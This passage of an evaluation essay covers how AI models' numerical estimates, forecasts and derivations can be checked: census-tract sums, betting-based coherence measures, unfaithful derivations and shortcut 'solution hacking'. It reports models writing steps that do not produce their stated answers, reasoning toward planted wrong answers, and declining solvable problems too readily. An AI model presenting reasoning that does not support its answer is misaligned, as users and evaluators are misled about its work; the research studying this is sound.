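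Averaging can't remove an error that a model of any size, including a frontier model, makes every time it answers a question. The item-level share of error has not yet been measured for frontier models, but two findings that Fortuna and Bertalanič cite suggest that it may not be small. Chuang and colleagues combined thirty reasoned answers per question and found large gains for weak models but none for the strongest. Two other groups found that more capable models make more closely correlated errors, although their tests used fixed answer options rather than estimates.

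One correct answer can also mislead because a model may fail on another attempt or on a closely related question. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 frontier models on a different kind of task. They used 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them, and grouped them into sets of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 85.8% when correct answers were required across repeated attempts and all the related versions.

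The tasks test perception, simple arithmetic and following instructions, so the percentages don't apply to numerical estimates. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved images. But the result shows that a frontier model can get an easy task right once and wrong when the task is repeated or slightly changed.

These failures differ from the errors on Fermi problems in how easily a tester can find them by asking again. Within four attempts, the five best models succeeded at least once in every group of questions, so they had the necessary ability but didn't always use it. Repeating a question would expose many such errors, because the answers would disagree. It wouldn't expose a stable error on a particular question, because the model would keep giving the same wrong answer. For Earth's age, a tester can repeat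 the question in several wordings to find occasional slips, but should also ask about obscure quantities with known values to learn how the model does on less famous ones.

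## Can a model's estimates be checked against one another?

A relation check compares a model's answers only with one another, so it doesn't need the known values that testing a model on obscure quantities still requires. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed such checks in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) for models whose answers people can't verify.

Even very capable systems can fail consistency checks. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human and rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. In 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings of the rotated and mirrored versions differed by more than 0.25.

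### Putting four ages in order

An ordering is the simplest relation to check. For example, these four ages must satisfy

oldest dated rock < Earth < oldest solids in the solar system < universe

The table shows the accepted ages and five wrong sets of answers, all in billions of years.

| Set of answers | Rock | Earth | Solids | Universe | In order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted values | 4.03 | 4.54 | 4.57 | 13.8 | yes |
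| Earth too old | 4.03 | 6.0 | 4.57 | 13.8 | no |
| Universe too young | 4.03 | 4.54 | 4.57 | 1.8 | no |
| Earth too young | 4.03 | 4.10 | 4.57 | 13.8 | yes |
| Universe too old | 4.03 | 4.54 | 4.57 | 100 | yes |
| All ages doubled | 8.06 | 9.08 | 9.14 | 27.6 | yes |

Four numbers can be arranged in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 different orders, so a model that picked the ages at random would have a 1 in 24 chance of passing. But the check is a weak test of the numbers' size, because multiplying all four by the same factor doesn't change their order.

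A tester can use one trusted value to check the scale of the others. If the tester knows Earth is 4.54 billion years old, the doubled set fails because its oldest rock, at 8.06 billion years, is older than Earth. The tester could also divide all four doubled ages by 9.08 / 4.54 = 2 to recover the correct values. This works only if every answer is wrong by the same factor, which is unlikely when much of a model's error is specific to each question. In the second row of the table, where only Earth's age is wrong, rescaling the ages to match Earth's known age would reduce the age of the universe from a correct 13.8 billion years to 10.4 billion.

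An equation that relates the ages to a different quantity can also reveal the doubling. If the model estimates the Hubble constant at 70 kilometres per second per megaparsec, 1/H₀ gives an age of about 14 billion years for the universe, which conflicts with the doubled estimate of 27.6 billion.

The tester should allow for rounding. Earth is only 0.6% younger than the solar system's oldest solids, so a model that answers 4.6 billion years for Earth and 4.57 billion for the solids gets their order wrong even though both answers are close to correct.

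### Do the neighbourhoods add up to the district?

A sum is a stricter test than an ordering because it depends on the size of every number. The US census provides thousands of ready-made sums. It divides each county into districts called tracts and each tract into smaller areas called block groups, so the populations of the block groups must add up to that of the tract. Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026), in *Same Place, Different Answer*, asked models about tracts and block groups in separate conversations and calculated

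coherence error = |sum of block-group estimates − tract estimate| / tract estimate

Here are the answers of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 for Tract 6609 in Chicago:

| Area | Census | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block group 1 | 884 | 1,050 | 1,350 |
| Block group 2 | 2,065 | 1,057 | 1,254 |
| Block group 3 | 2,682 | 1,247 | 1,842 |
| Sum of block groups | 5,631 | 3,354 | 4,446 |
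| Whole tract | 5,631 | 3,218 | 5,821 |
| Coherence error | 0% | 4.2% | 23.6% |

GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates for the block groups nearly add up to its estimate for the whole tract, but both totals are about 40% too low. Grok 4.7's estimate for the whole tract is within 4% of the census value, but its estimates for the block groups add up to much less than that value.

The first part of the study covered 30 tracts and their 89 block groups, all in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. Each prompt gave the area's census code, a short description, a point inside it and its land area. The two models each answered every question three times. The median coherence error, computed from the average of the three answers, was 12.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 12.6% for Grok 4.7.

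Some of this could be random variation, since two answers about the same area typically differed by 12% to 14%. To find out how much, Shah and colleagues adjusted each model's average answers so that they added up exactly. They then added the random variation back and measured the coherence error again, repeating this 1,000 times. Random variation alone produced a median coherence error of 4.8% to 6.4%, depending on the model and the method of simulation. None of the simulations reached the observed 12.0% or 12.6%.

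Seven more combinations of model and reasoning setting failed by more than random variation could explain. Letting GPT-6.1 Sol reason for longer made its answers more repeatable but not more coherent. Its coherence error was 12.0% at low reasoning effort, 12.6% at medium and 13.4% at high.

### The 300-tract confirmation

Shah and colleagues then wrote down their predictions and tests before asking any model about a larger sample. It consisted of 300 Cook County tracts with 964 block groups:

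- all 49 tracts with six or seven block groups
- 60 tracts with a single block group, drawn at random from 164
- 191 tracts with two to five block groups

Three OpenAI models estimated the population and the number of housing units in each area, three times per question, and their answers were compared with exact counts from the 2020 census. The median coherence error was 16.0% to 28.6%, depending on the model and the quantity. In 97.5% of simulations, random variation alone produced an error below a threshold that ranged from 6.0% to 11.2%.

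The direction of the error depended on the number of block groups. The table shows the median difference between the sum of the block-group populations and the tract estimate.

| Block groups in the tract | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same area) | −17% | −27% | −29% |
| 2 | −2% | −12% | −7% |
| 3 | +9% | +1% | +10% |
| 4 | +21% | +11% | +8% |
| 5 | +29% | +16% | +30% |
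| 6 or 7 | +37% | +24% | +44% |

The first row shows the clearest failure. When a tract has only one block group, the two cover the same land and have the same residents. The prompts differed only in the type of area, its code and the description, yet the models' estimates were 17% to 29% lower when the prompt called the area a block group instead of a tract.

The models estimated the tract populations rather than recalling them, since at most 3 of each model's roughly 890 answers matched the census count. All three did give the exact 2020 population of Cook County every time, so they would have passed a recall check on the county.

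### Why pulling estimates towards a typical size breaks the sum

Models' estimates on Fermi problems were biased towards about a million. A similar bias can explain the census results, because tracts and block groups have different typical sizes.

Suppose a typical tract has 3,600 residents and a typical block group has 1,200. One tract has 6,000 residents, in five block groups of 800, 900, 1,000, 1,300 and 2,000. If each of a model's estimates is halfway between the true value and the typical one, its block-group estimates are 1,000, 1,050, 1,100, 1,250 and 1,600, which still add up to 6,000. Its estimate for the whole tract is halfway between 6,000 and 3,600, or 4,800. The block-group estimates therefore add up to 25% more than the tract estimate.

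The same calculation works for any tract. If it has a population of T and k block groups, then

sum of block-group estimates = (T + 1,200k) / 2

tract estimate = (T + 3,600) / 2

difference = 600 × (k − 3)

The population T cancels, so the difference depends only on the number of block groups. It is negative for one or two block groups, zero for three and positive for four or more, similar to the pattern in the 300-tract study. For a tract with a single block group of 1,500 residents, the model's estimates would be 1,350 for the block group and 2,550 for the tract.

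The actual answers showed this pull. In the 30-tract study, when one block group had ten times the population of another, GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates typically differed by a factor of 4 and Grok 4.7's by a factor of 2.2. The areas that were both a tract and a block group had a median population of 1,526. When the prompt called them block groups, GPT-6.1 Sol's median estimate was 1,228, close to the county's median block-group population of 1,218. GPT-5.4's block-group estimates were good, but its tract estimates were much too high.

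Other estimators have this problem too. Shah and colleagues fitted ordinary statistical formulas that estimated one area at a time from details such as its land area and location. These formulas had coherence errors of 12.3% to 16.8% and the same shortfall for two block groups and excess for five. Estimates can contradict one another even when each is a reasonable response to uncertainty.

### Reconciling the estimates

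Shah and colleagues compared several ways to make the estimates agree. One averages the tract estimate with the sum of its block-group estimates, then scales the block-group estimates to match the new total. In the invented example, the new total is (4,800 + 6,000) / 2 = 5,400, which is closer to the true 6,000 than the model's tract estimate of 4,800. But scaling reduces every block-group estimate by 10%, even though their sum was correct.

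In the 30-tract study, this method lowered the median error of the tract estimates in all nine settings, by 2.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The error fell from 15.0% to 11.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 16.7% to 13.8% for Grok 4.7. The accuracy of the block-group estimates changed by at most 3.4 points in either direction.

An even simpler correction is to discard the tract estimate and use the sum of the block group estimates. The next table compares the methods for GPT-6.1 Sol's population estimates, using about half of the 300 tracts. A typical error of 1.20 means the median estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.20, or about 20%.

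| Method | Typical error, tracts | Typical error, block groups |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions, no repair | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Ask about the tract 12 times and average | 1.19 | not applicable |
| Ask about the tract and its block groups together | 1.19 | 1.26 |
| Average the two totals and scale | 1.15 | 1.23 |
| Use the sum of the block groups | 1.14 | 1.20 |

Asking about the tract twelve times barely helped, as expected if most of the error is the same each time. Asking about its block groups gives estimates with partly different errors. The number of block groups is also informative in itself, so Shah and colleagues tried multiplying it by the average population per block group implied by the model's estimate for the county. That gave a typical error of 1.25, so the individual block-group estimates did contribute something. The researchers had not predicted which simple method would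 do best, so the ranking needs confirmation.

When one prompt asked for a tract and all its block groups, the answers added up almost perfectly because the models chose a total and divided it, often in proportion to land area. In the 30-tract study, the median error for block groups rose from 29.7% to 38.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 32.2% to 36.1% for Grok 4.7. Block-group estimates got worse in four of the five settings tested, the exception being GPT-6.1 Sol.

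Partial hints worked less well. Telling the models how many block groups a tract had reduced the coherence error in two of three settings. Quoting a model's own tract estimate in each block-group question helped none of them. GPT-5.4 divided the quoted total by about three, regardless of how many block groups the tract had.

### A formula that adds up and is badly wrong

Shah and colleagues also estimated each population by multiplying land area by the average population density of Cook County, 2,156 people per square kilometre. For Tract 6609, which covers 1.811 square kilometres, this gives about 3,900 people instead of 5,631. The land areas of a tract's block groups add up to that of the tract, so their estimated populations add up to the tract's estimate and the formula's coherence error is always zero. But its median error for the 30 tracts was 62%, compared with 15.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol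 and 16.7% for Grok 4.7.

Across the nine settings, however, models with a higher coherence error also tended to be less accurate. The rank correlation between coherence error and tract error was 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Including the four statistical formulas lowered it to 0.63.

These results are compatible because, in all nine settings, models estimated one area at a time and weren't told that the answers would be added up. Under those conditions, a large coherence error is a sign that the model has little information about the areas. The density formula's estimates add up because of how the formula works, and models given all the areas together produced estimates that added up because they divided a total. In both cases, coherence no longer depends on how much information the estimator has. A tester can use coherence error to compare models that work in the same way,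 but it is less reliable for a model that someone has adjusted to pass the check.

Coherence error also helped find bad estimates within some settings. Flagging every tract with a coherence error above 10% would have caught 9 of the 10 tracts for which Grok 4.7 was wrong by more than 20%. Flagging the same number at random would have caught about 6.

### The same quantity in other units

Another relation check is to request the same quantity in two different units. If a model gives Earth's age as 4.54 billion years, it should also give 1.43 × 10¹⁷ seconds. Agreement shows that the model can convert the units, but it adds no evidence that the age is correct, because the model may have converted the same memorized number.

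Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, tested this with 3,600 arithmetic word problems, rewriting their quantities as fractions, percentages, words, scientific notation or smaller units without changing the correct answer. Five systems that anyone can download attempted both the original and the rewritten versions. At first, all five seemed to fail on scientific notation, but most of the failures came from the grading program, which accepted "1.494e4" and rejected "1.494 x 10^4". The table shows the share of rewritten problems that each system solved.

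| System | Scientific notation, original grading | Scientific notation, corrected grading | Smaller units, corrected grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | 34.7% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion, 4-bit version | 14.5% | 90.2% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion, 8-bit version | 22.6% | 88.6% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.7% | 98.8% | 97.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.5% | 99.6% | 69.9% |

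Many of the larger Qwen systems' remaining failures were answers cut off by the length limit. Mistral Small 4's failures with smaller units were real errors. It had solved 98.0% of the same problems in their original units. Of its 301 wrong answers, 265 were off by exactly a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000. The task in one problem was to find the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long. The model correctly calculated 3,630 centimetres but then answered "3630 meters" instead of 36.3.

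These errors depended heavily on the type of problem. Mistral Small 4 solved 98.0% of the problems about combining two volumes in smaller units, but only 44.3% of those about repeated lengths, such as the boards. A correct conversion in one type of problem is therefore weak evidence that the model will convert correctly in another.

Atta-Duncan also tested whether disagreement between versions could serve as a warning. On a set of easy problems, the rewritten quantities led to disagreement in 122 of 1,200 cases, but the method's final answer was wrong in only one of them. Rewording the problem without changing the numbers led to disagreement in 15 cases. Whenever all three versions agreed, the answer was correct, but the problems supplied every number the model needed. If a model had to estimate a number itself, such as the population of a tract, it could convert a wrong estimate correctly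 in every version and produce answers that matched but were wrong.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

Relation checks are especially useful for forecasts, because nobody can know the right answer yet. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the men's 100-metre world record in several future years. The record can only stay the same or fall, but some forecasts rose. They also asked for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, that it would not. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but GPT-4's totals were off by more than 20 percentage points in 10.9% of cases.

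Telling GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering reduced that share to 2.9%. But the model did no better on other checks, such as giving the same probability for two wordings of the same question. So a model passing one check is not good evidence that it will pass the rest.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compares different kinds of contradiction by measuring how much profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting them. Suppose a model gives each of two opposing candidates a 60% chance of winning an election. If those probabilities were used as betting prices, a bettor could sell a ticket on each candidate for $0.60, with each ticket paying $1 if that candidate wins. The bettor would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1, making at least $0.20 whoever wins. If the model's probabilities obeyed all the rules of probability,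 no bettor could guarantee a profit this way.

The researchers applied ten checks to a range of models that are now old and compared the results with accuracy once the outcomes were known. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The most informative check used the rule

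P(A) × P(B if A happens) = P(A and B)

On questions from prediction markets, models that broke this rule more tended to forecast worse, with a correlation of 0.92 between violations and the Brier score. On questions from news articles, the correlation was 0.71. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question would perfectly pass the check on an event and its opposite. That check was a poor guide to accuracy, with correlations of 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions.

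Paleka and colleagues also adjusted a model's forecasts to remove the contradictions. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on others, and their accuracy did not reliably improve.

### What later forecasting tests found

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied the betting measure to 15 newer models. They asked the models for the probabilities of 14 related events, such as a share price rising by more than a certain amount the next day, and calculated the profit that a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. This profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the models ranked similarly on both measures, with a correlation of 0.91.

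How the questions were asked made a large difference. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 events in one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions almost disappeared. When they asked about one event at a time and added an irrelevant remark, such as the user's phone battery being at 70%, the contradictions usually grew, in some cases by about a factor of ten. They also note that coherent estimates can still be wrong, since a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

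Other tests found few contradictions. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models did very well on two consistency checks on the probabilities they gave for different outcomes of the same event. Systems that divide a question among several models are more prone to contradictions. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) describes four AI specialists that each estimated the chance that the largest US stock-market launch of an AI start-up in 2026 would come from a different sector. The four sectors covered every possibility, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 250%.

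Kotawala repairs such forecasts by moving them to the nearest set of probabilities that obeys the rules. If the true probabilities obey the same rules, this always reduces the total squared error of any set that breaks them. For example, suppose a model gives 60% to each of two candidates whose true chances are 70% and 30%. The nearest consistent pair is 50% and 50%:

before: (0.6 − 0.7)² + (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.10

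after: (0.5 − 0.7)² + (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.08

The total error falls, but the estimate for the first candidate gets worse. This may be one reason the adjustment by Paleka and colleagues didn't reliably help, since it kept only the new forecast for the original question. Models can also be trained to give more coherent probabilities, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews several experiments in which this worked.

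A contradiction still doesn't show which estimate to trust. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, studied this with questions for which he could calculate the exact answer. In one, several sources report on whether a factory will close, and one of them is a newspaper that may be careful or careless. The correct probabilities are 25.8% that the newspaper is careful, 11.4% that the factory closes if it is, and 37.4% that the factory closes if it isn't. The overall chance of closure must therefore be

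0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked seven current models for the overall probability and, separately, for the parts. The overall estimate differed from the one calculated from the parts by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. For some other models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, clear differences remained when he reworded the questions. Within every model, errors tended to be larger when the two estimates were further apart. This is partly unavoidable, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

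When Gemini 3.8 Flash's two results clearly disagreed, the one calculated from the parts was closer to the truth 64% of the time, compared with 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Adding up the parts worked well for census tracts, but here it would usually have made Haiku's answers worse. A tester therefore needs some questions with known answers to find out which of a model's conflicting estimates is usually better.

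## What if the model already knows the answer it should reach?

When a question has a known answer, the model may have memorised it. This is harmless in a recall check, which tests memory, but a derivation check relies on the result having come from the steps. Suppose a model calculates an age of 4.54 billion years from the uranium and lead in a sample. If it has memorised Earth's age, it can write steps that lead to that number, so the correct result may not show that it can handle half-lives, logarithms and units.

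Take the simplified sample with 1.022 atoms of lead-206 for every atom of uranium-238. A model might write

t = log₁₀(1 + 1.022) / 0.155 = 4.54 billion years

The age is correct, but the model has used the wrong logarithm, and the expression in the middle equals about 2 billion years. Written reasoning that ends in the correct answer but does not justify it is an unfaithful derivation. Errors that cancel by accident can also produce one, but here the model's calculation doesn't give the number it wrote down.

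### Answers that come before the steps

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, at various points in their written reasoning and made them answer immediately. They also trained probes, which are small programs that predict the final answer from the numbers inside the model. For comparison, another language model read the same unfinished text and tried to tell which answer the reasoning had reached.

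On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that mostly requires recall, the interrupted models and the probes accurately gave the final answer from the start, well before it was apparent from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, whose graduate-level science questions take several steps, all three methods began near chance and improved together, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Stopping once a probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. This suggests that the models could usually have answered the recall questions without most of the steps they wrote.

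But probes can mislead. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) applied a probe to a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, just before it mentioned a wrong candidate answer. The probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time and the model's eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, which is close to chance. It was detecting the candidate the model was about to name, which need not be its final answer. In a different set-up, with another model and MMLU questions, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. This objection doesn't affect the interrupted answers, which show directly that a model could answer without the remaining steps.

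Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, trained models to give particular wrong answers to questions they had previously answered correctly, then let them reason as usual. Some models wrote reasoning that led to the planted answer. Models gave the planted answers less often in maths and logic, and larger models gave them less often than smaller ones. Models that had learned to reason by being rewarded for correct results also gave them less often than models that had learned by imitating another model's reasoning.

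In one experiment, Wang and colleagues also inserted a misleading remark into the reasoning, pointing to a different wrong answer from the one planted in the model's memory. On maths and logic questions, an 8-billion-parameter model gave the planted answer 38% of the time and the remark's answer another 38%. The models in this study had at most 32 billion parameters and are now old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current models.

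*Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (Ikram, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a forced derivation. To get realistic examples of pupils' errors, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 which wrong answer to reach. In one problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, her husband adds 5, she uses 3 and has 12 left. The model set up x − 3 + 5 = 12 and correctly found x = 10. It then added that, because she had used 3 of her original spoons, the package held 10 − 6 = 4, the answer it had been told to reach.

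A grading model gave 23.8% of the 26,584 solutions the lowest mark, which covers forced endings like this one and other incoherent reasoning. The researchers had told the model that wrote the solutions to reach wrong answers, so this figure doesn't show how often models force an ending without that instruction.

### Unfaithful derivations in quantum field theory

*LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in difficult physics. Its test, QFT-Bench, has 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of particle physics. The problems range from hard graduate exercises to easy research questions, and each has a formula as its answer. A program checked whether the model's formula was equivalent to the reference answer, and Claude Opus 5 decided the cases the program couldn't confirm.

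Twelve of the 39 models scored above 95%, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved every problem. Claude Opus 5 then judged whether each derivation supported its final answer, leaving out responses that showed too little working to assess. On average across the models, 7.2% of correct answers had derivations that didn't support them. The rate was roughly 20% to 40% for Meta's Llama models and close to zero for several of the strongest models. Within a model family, the rate fell steadily as accuracy rose.

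One of the Llama examples asks for the determinant of a two-by-two matrix of overlaps between two quantum states, in terms of two parameters, h and c. The two off-diagonal entries are equal, so the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries minus the square of the off-diagonal entry.

1. Llama 4 Maverick calculated the overlap of the second state with itself as 4h² + 8h² + 16h² + 8h = 28h² + 8h. This is wrong. The correct value is 4h(2h + 1), or 8h² + 4h.
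2. It then filled in the table. The first diagonal entry, 4h + c/2, and the shared entry, 6h, were correct. For the last entry it wrote 4h(2h + 1), explaining that it had "simplified" the overlap to this. But the two expressions aren't equal. If h is 1, the model's own result is 36 and the entry in the table is 12.
3. It calculated the determinant from the table and got 2h(16h² + 2ch − 10h + c), which matches the reference answer.

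If the model had used its own result from the first step, it would have got

(4h + c/2) × (28h² + 8h) − (6h)² = 2h(56h² + 7ch − 2h + 2c)

When h and c both equal 1, this is 126, but the correct determinant is 18. The correct entry didn't come from the displayed calculation, and Liu and colleagues suggest that models retrieve such values from memory.

Claude Opus 4.6 did something similar when calculating the central charge, a quantity that depends on a parameter λ in this problem. The last expression it displayed simplifies to 2 for every λ. The model then mentioned "careful sign tracking (which many references confirm)" and gave the correct formula, −12λ² + 12λ − 2. For λ = 2 the correct value is −26, so fixing a sign in the displayed expression could not have produced that value.

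The 7.2% average is rough. When three specialists reviewed 60 responses, Claude Opus 5's judgments matched theirs 98% of the time on correctness but only 73% on faithfulness. Liu and colleagues don't say whether its judgments were too strict or too lenient. They also count derivations whose errors cancel, so not all the cases they count involve recall.

### When a familiar formula replaces a correct derivation

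A model can also report a familiar result even though the problem, or its own calculation, calls for a different one. Liu and colleagues call this a strong-prior error. In one problem, the model Kimi K3 had to find the charge associated with a particular symmetry. The problem specified the symmetry in a way that also fixed the scale of the charge. Kimi K3 derived the correct expression but then multiplied it by the coupling constant e so that the first term would match the usual definition of electric charge, which made the final answer wrong.

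The exercise with two of Patterson's meteorites could lead to the same error. A model might correctly calculate 4.51 billion years and then report the more famous 4.54. A tester who compared the reported age only with the reference value would see a perfect match.

Strong-prior errors made up 23.4% of the failures among the higher-scoring half of the models and 13.4% among the rest. Strong models make fewer errors of every kind, but a larger share of their errors come from familiar results. A model with 95% accuracy fails about 4 of the 75 problems, and at the 23.4% rate about one of those would be a strong-prior error. A model with 50% accuracy fails about 38, and at the 13.4% rate about five would be.

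*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) found that memory can also either help or hurt models when they solve riddles. It tested whether nine models could complete well-known riddles from the first 40% of the words, then compared the results with how well the models solved the riddles. The more closely models had memorised a riddle, the more likely they were to solve it in its original form, and the less likely they were to solve a version reworded so that the remembered answer no longer applied.

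### Correct answers reached by shortcuts

A derivation can be free of contradictions and still avoid the reasoning that the problem tests. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) call this solution hacking. They define it as reaching the correct answer but replacing the intended reasoning at an essential step with a shortcut, such as a guess, a numerical search or a formula from memory. An unusual method doesn't count as a shortcut if experts in the field would accept it.

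One physics problem is to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope whose unstretched length is zero. The model got stuck on the forces, then wrote that it recalled the answer was a parabola and added, "I've seen this." It then gave a two-line justification. The answer is right, but the problem was meant to test whether the model could derive the shape from the law of elasticity.

Whether a model can legitimately try out candidate answers depends on how it does so. In one chemistry problem, the model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed the 81% and stopped, without calculating the percentages for thallium carbonate (87%) and thallium nitrate (77%). Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut. They accept another solution in which the model first derived an equation from the data, then tried iron and used the equation to rule out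 the alternatives.

Some of Ren and colleagues' classifications are debatable. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby and found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues call this a shortcut because the model searched instead of using number theory. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the match proves that the answer is right. An answer reached by a shortcut in their sense can therefore still be well supported.

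Ren and colleagues had 21 specialists with doctorates check 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry for shortcuts, with one specialist per solution. The specialists did not see the verdict of an earlier automatic check. They found shortcuts in 35.2% of the solutions, but this is not an estimate of the general rate, because the sample deliberately included many solutions that the automatic check had flagged.

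The researchers used these labels to develop an automatic judge, a majority vote of three language models in which no model voted on its own solutions. The judge agreed with the specialists 75.4% of the time. It caught only 61% of the shortcuts they had found and flagged 17% of the solutions they considered sound.

Here are its results for some of the eleven models on competition problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam:

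| Model | Correct answers | Share of correct answers reached by a shortcut | Correct without a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

The share of correct answers reached by a shortcut ranged from 8.2% to 44.1%. GPT-5.5 had the most correct answers overall, but Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had more correct answers reached without a shortcut.

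Shortcuts were also more common on harder problems. The judge flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. These percentages include solutions with wrong answers, so they measure something slightly different from the table. Difficulty is probably not the only cause, since the rate was only 16% on PHYBench, a hard physics test, perhaps because a formula is harder to guess and check than a whole number or the name of a compound. Earth's age is also very easy to guess and check.

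Ren and colleagues describe all these rates as lower bounds, because the judge missed more shortcuts in the expert sample than it wrongly flagged. That depends on how common shortcuts are. Suppose that 10 solutions in 100 use one. With the error rates from the expert sample, the judge would flag

0.61 × 10 + 0.17 × 90 ≈ 21

which is twice the true number. It would flag too few only if the true rate were above about 30%. False alarms are probably rarer on ordinary solutions than in the expert sample, given the 2.2% on textbook problems. An earlier version of the judge also flagged too few once the researchers had corrected for the make-up of the sample. Even so, a low rate such as Gemini's 8.2% could be wrong in either direction.

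### What happens when shortcuts are forbidden?

If a model takes a shortcut on a problem it could also solve properly, it should do just as well when the shortcut is forbidden. Ren and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their strictest instruction required the model to state its planned derivation first and mark each key step as derived or guessed. It also allowed the model to reply that it couldn't solve the problem rigorously.

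On a set of hard mathematics problems, the share of correct answers fell from 50.6% to 37.3%. The share that were correct without a shortcut fell only from 41.2% to 35.2%. These figures come from the paper's introduction, and its detailed results give somewhat different ones:

| Problems | Correct answers | Correct without a shortcut | Model declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics, introduction | 50.6% → 37.3% | 41.2% → 35.2% | 0% → 27.3% |
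| Mathematics, detailed results | 52.8% → 44.0% | 41.8% → 40.6% | 0% → 27.7% |
| All three subjects, detailed results | 41.5% → 33.3% | 34.7% → 31.3% | 0% → 22.5% |

In every row, the share of correct answers fell by more than the share of correct answers reached without a shortcut, so much of the lost score had depended on shortcuts. In the first row, the total fell by 13.3 percentage points, of which 7.3 were shortcut answers. The other 6 points were answers the judge had considered sound, so the instruction also made models give up on problems they could solve.

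Ren and colleagues argue that the models lacked the ability to derive the lost answers, since otherwise the number of properly derived answers would have risen. The models may instead have declined too readily once the instruction allowed it. On competition mathematics, a milder instruction, which asked the model to show that its answer was the only possible one, raised correct answers without a shortcut from 51.9% to 56.2%, so at least some of the shortcuts on those problems had been unnecessary.

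### Why the two studies' rates differ

These studies don't show that shortcuts are more common than unfaithful derivations, even though most of Ren and colleagues' rates are above 7.2%, because they measured different things. Liu and colleagues asked whether the answer follows from the written steps, while Ren and colleagues asked whether the steps include the reasoning that the problem tests. A numerical search that reaches the right answer without contradiction is faithful by Liu and colleagues' definition but can be a shortcut by Ren and colleagues'. The elastic rope example counts as a shortcut, but Liu and colleagues' judge might have left it out because a recalled result with two lines of support is too little to assess.

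The problems differed as well. Liu and colleagues wrote or adapted theirs so that models couldn't easily retrieve the answers, which are formulas. Many of the problems Ren and colleagues used have answers that a model can guess and then check. Liu and colleagues also tested newer models, including several from September 2026.

Finally, Liu and colleagues' judge saw the reference solution and answer, while Ren and colleagues' judge saw neither. Yeadon and colleagues found that models report far fewer errors in a derivation when told that its answer is correct, so seeing a matching answer may have made Liu and colleagues' judge more lenient. Models can be compared within each study, but the difference between 7.2% and 44.1% has no clear meaning.

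### Schwartz's experiment with Claude Opus 4.5

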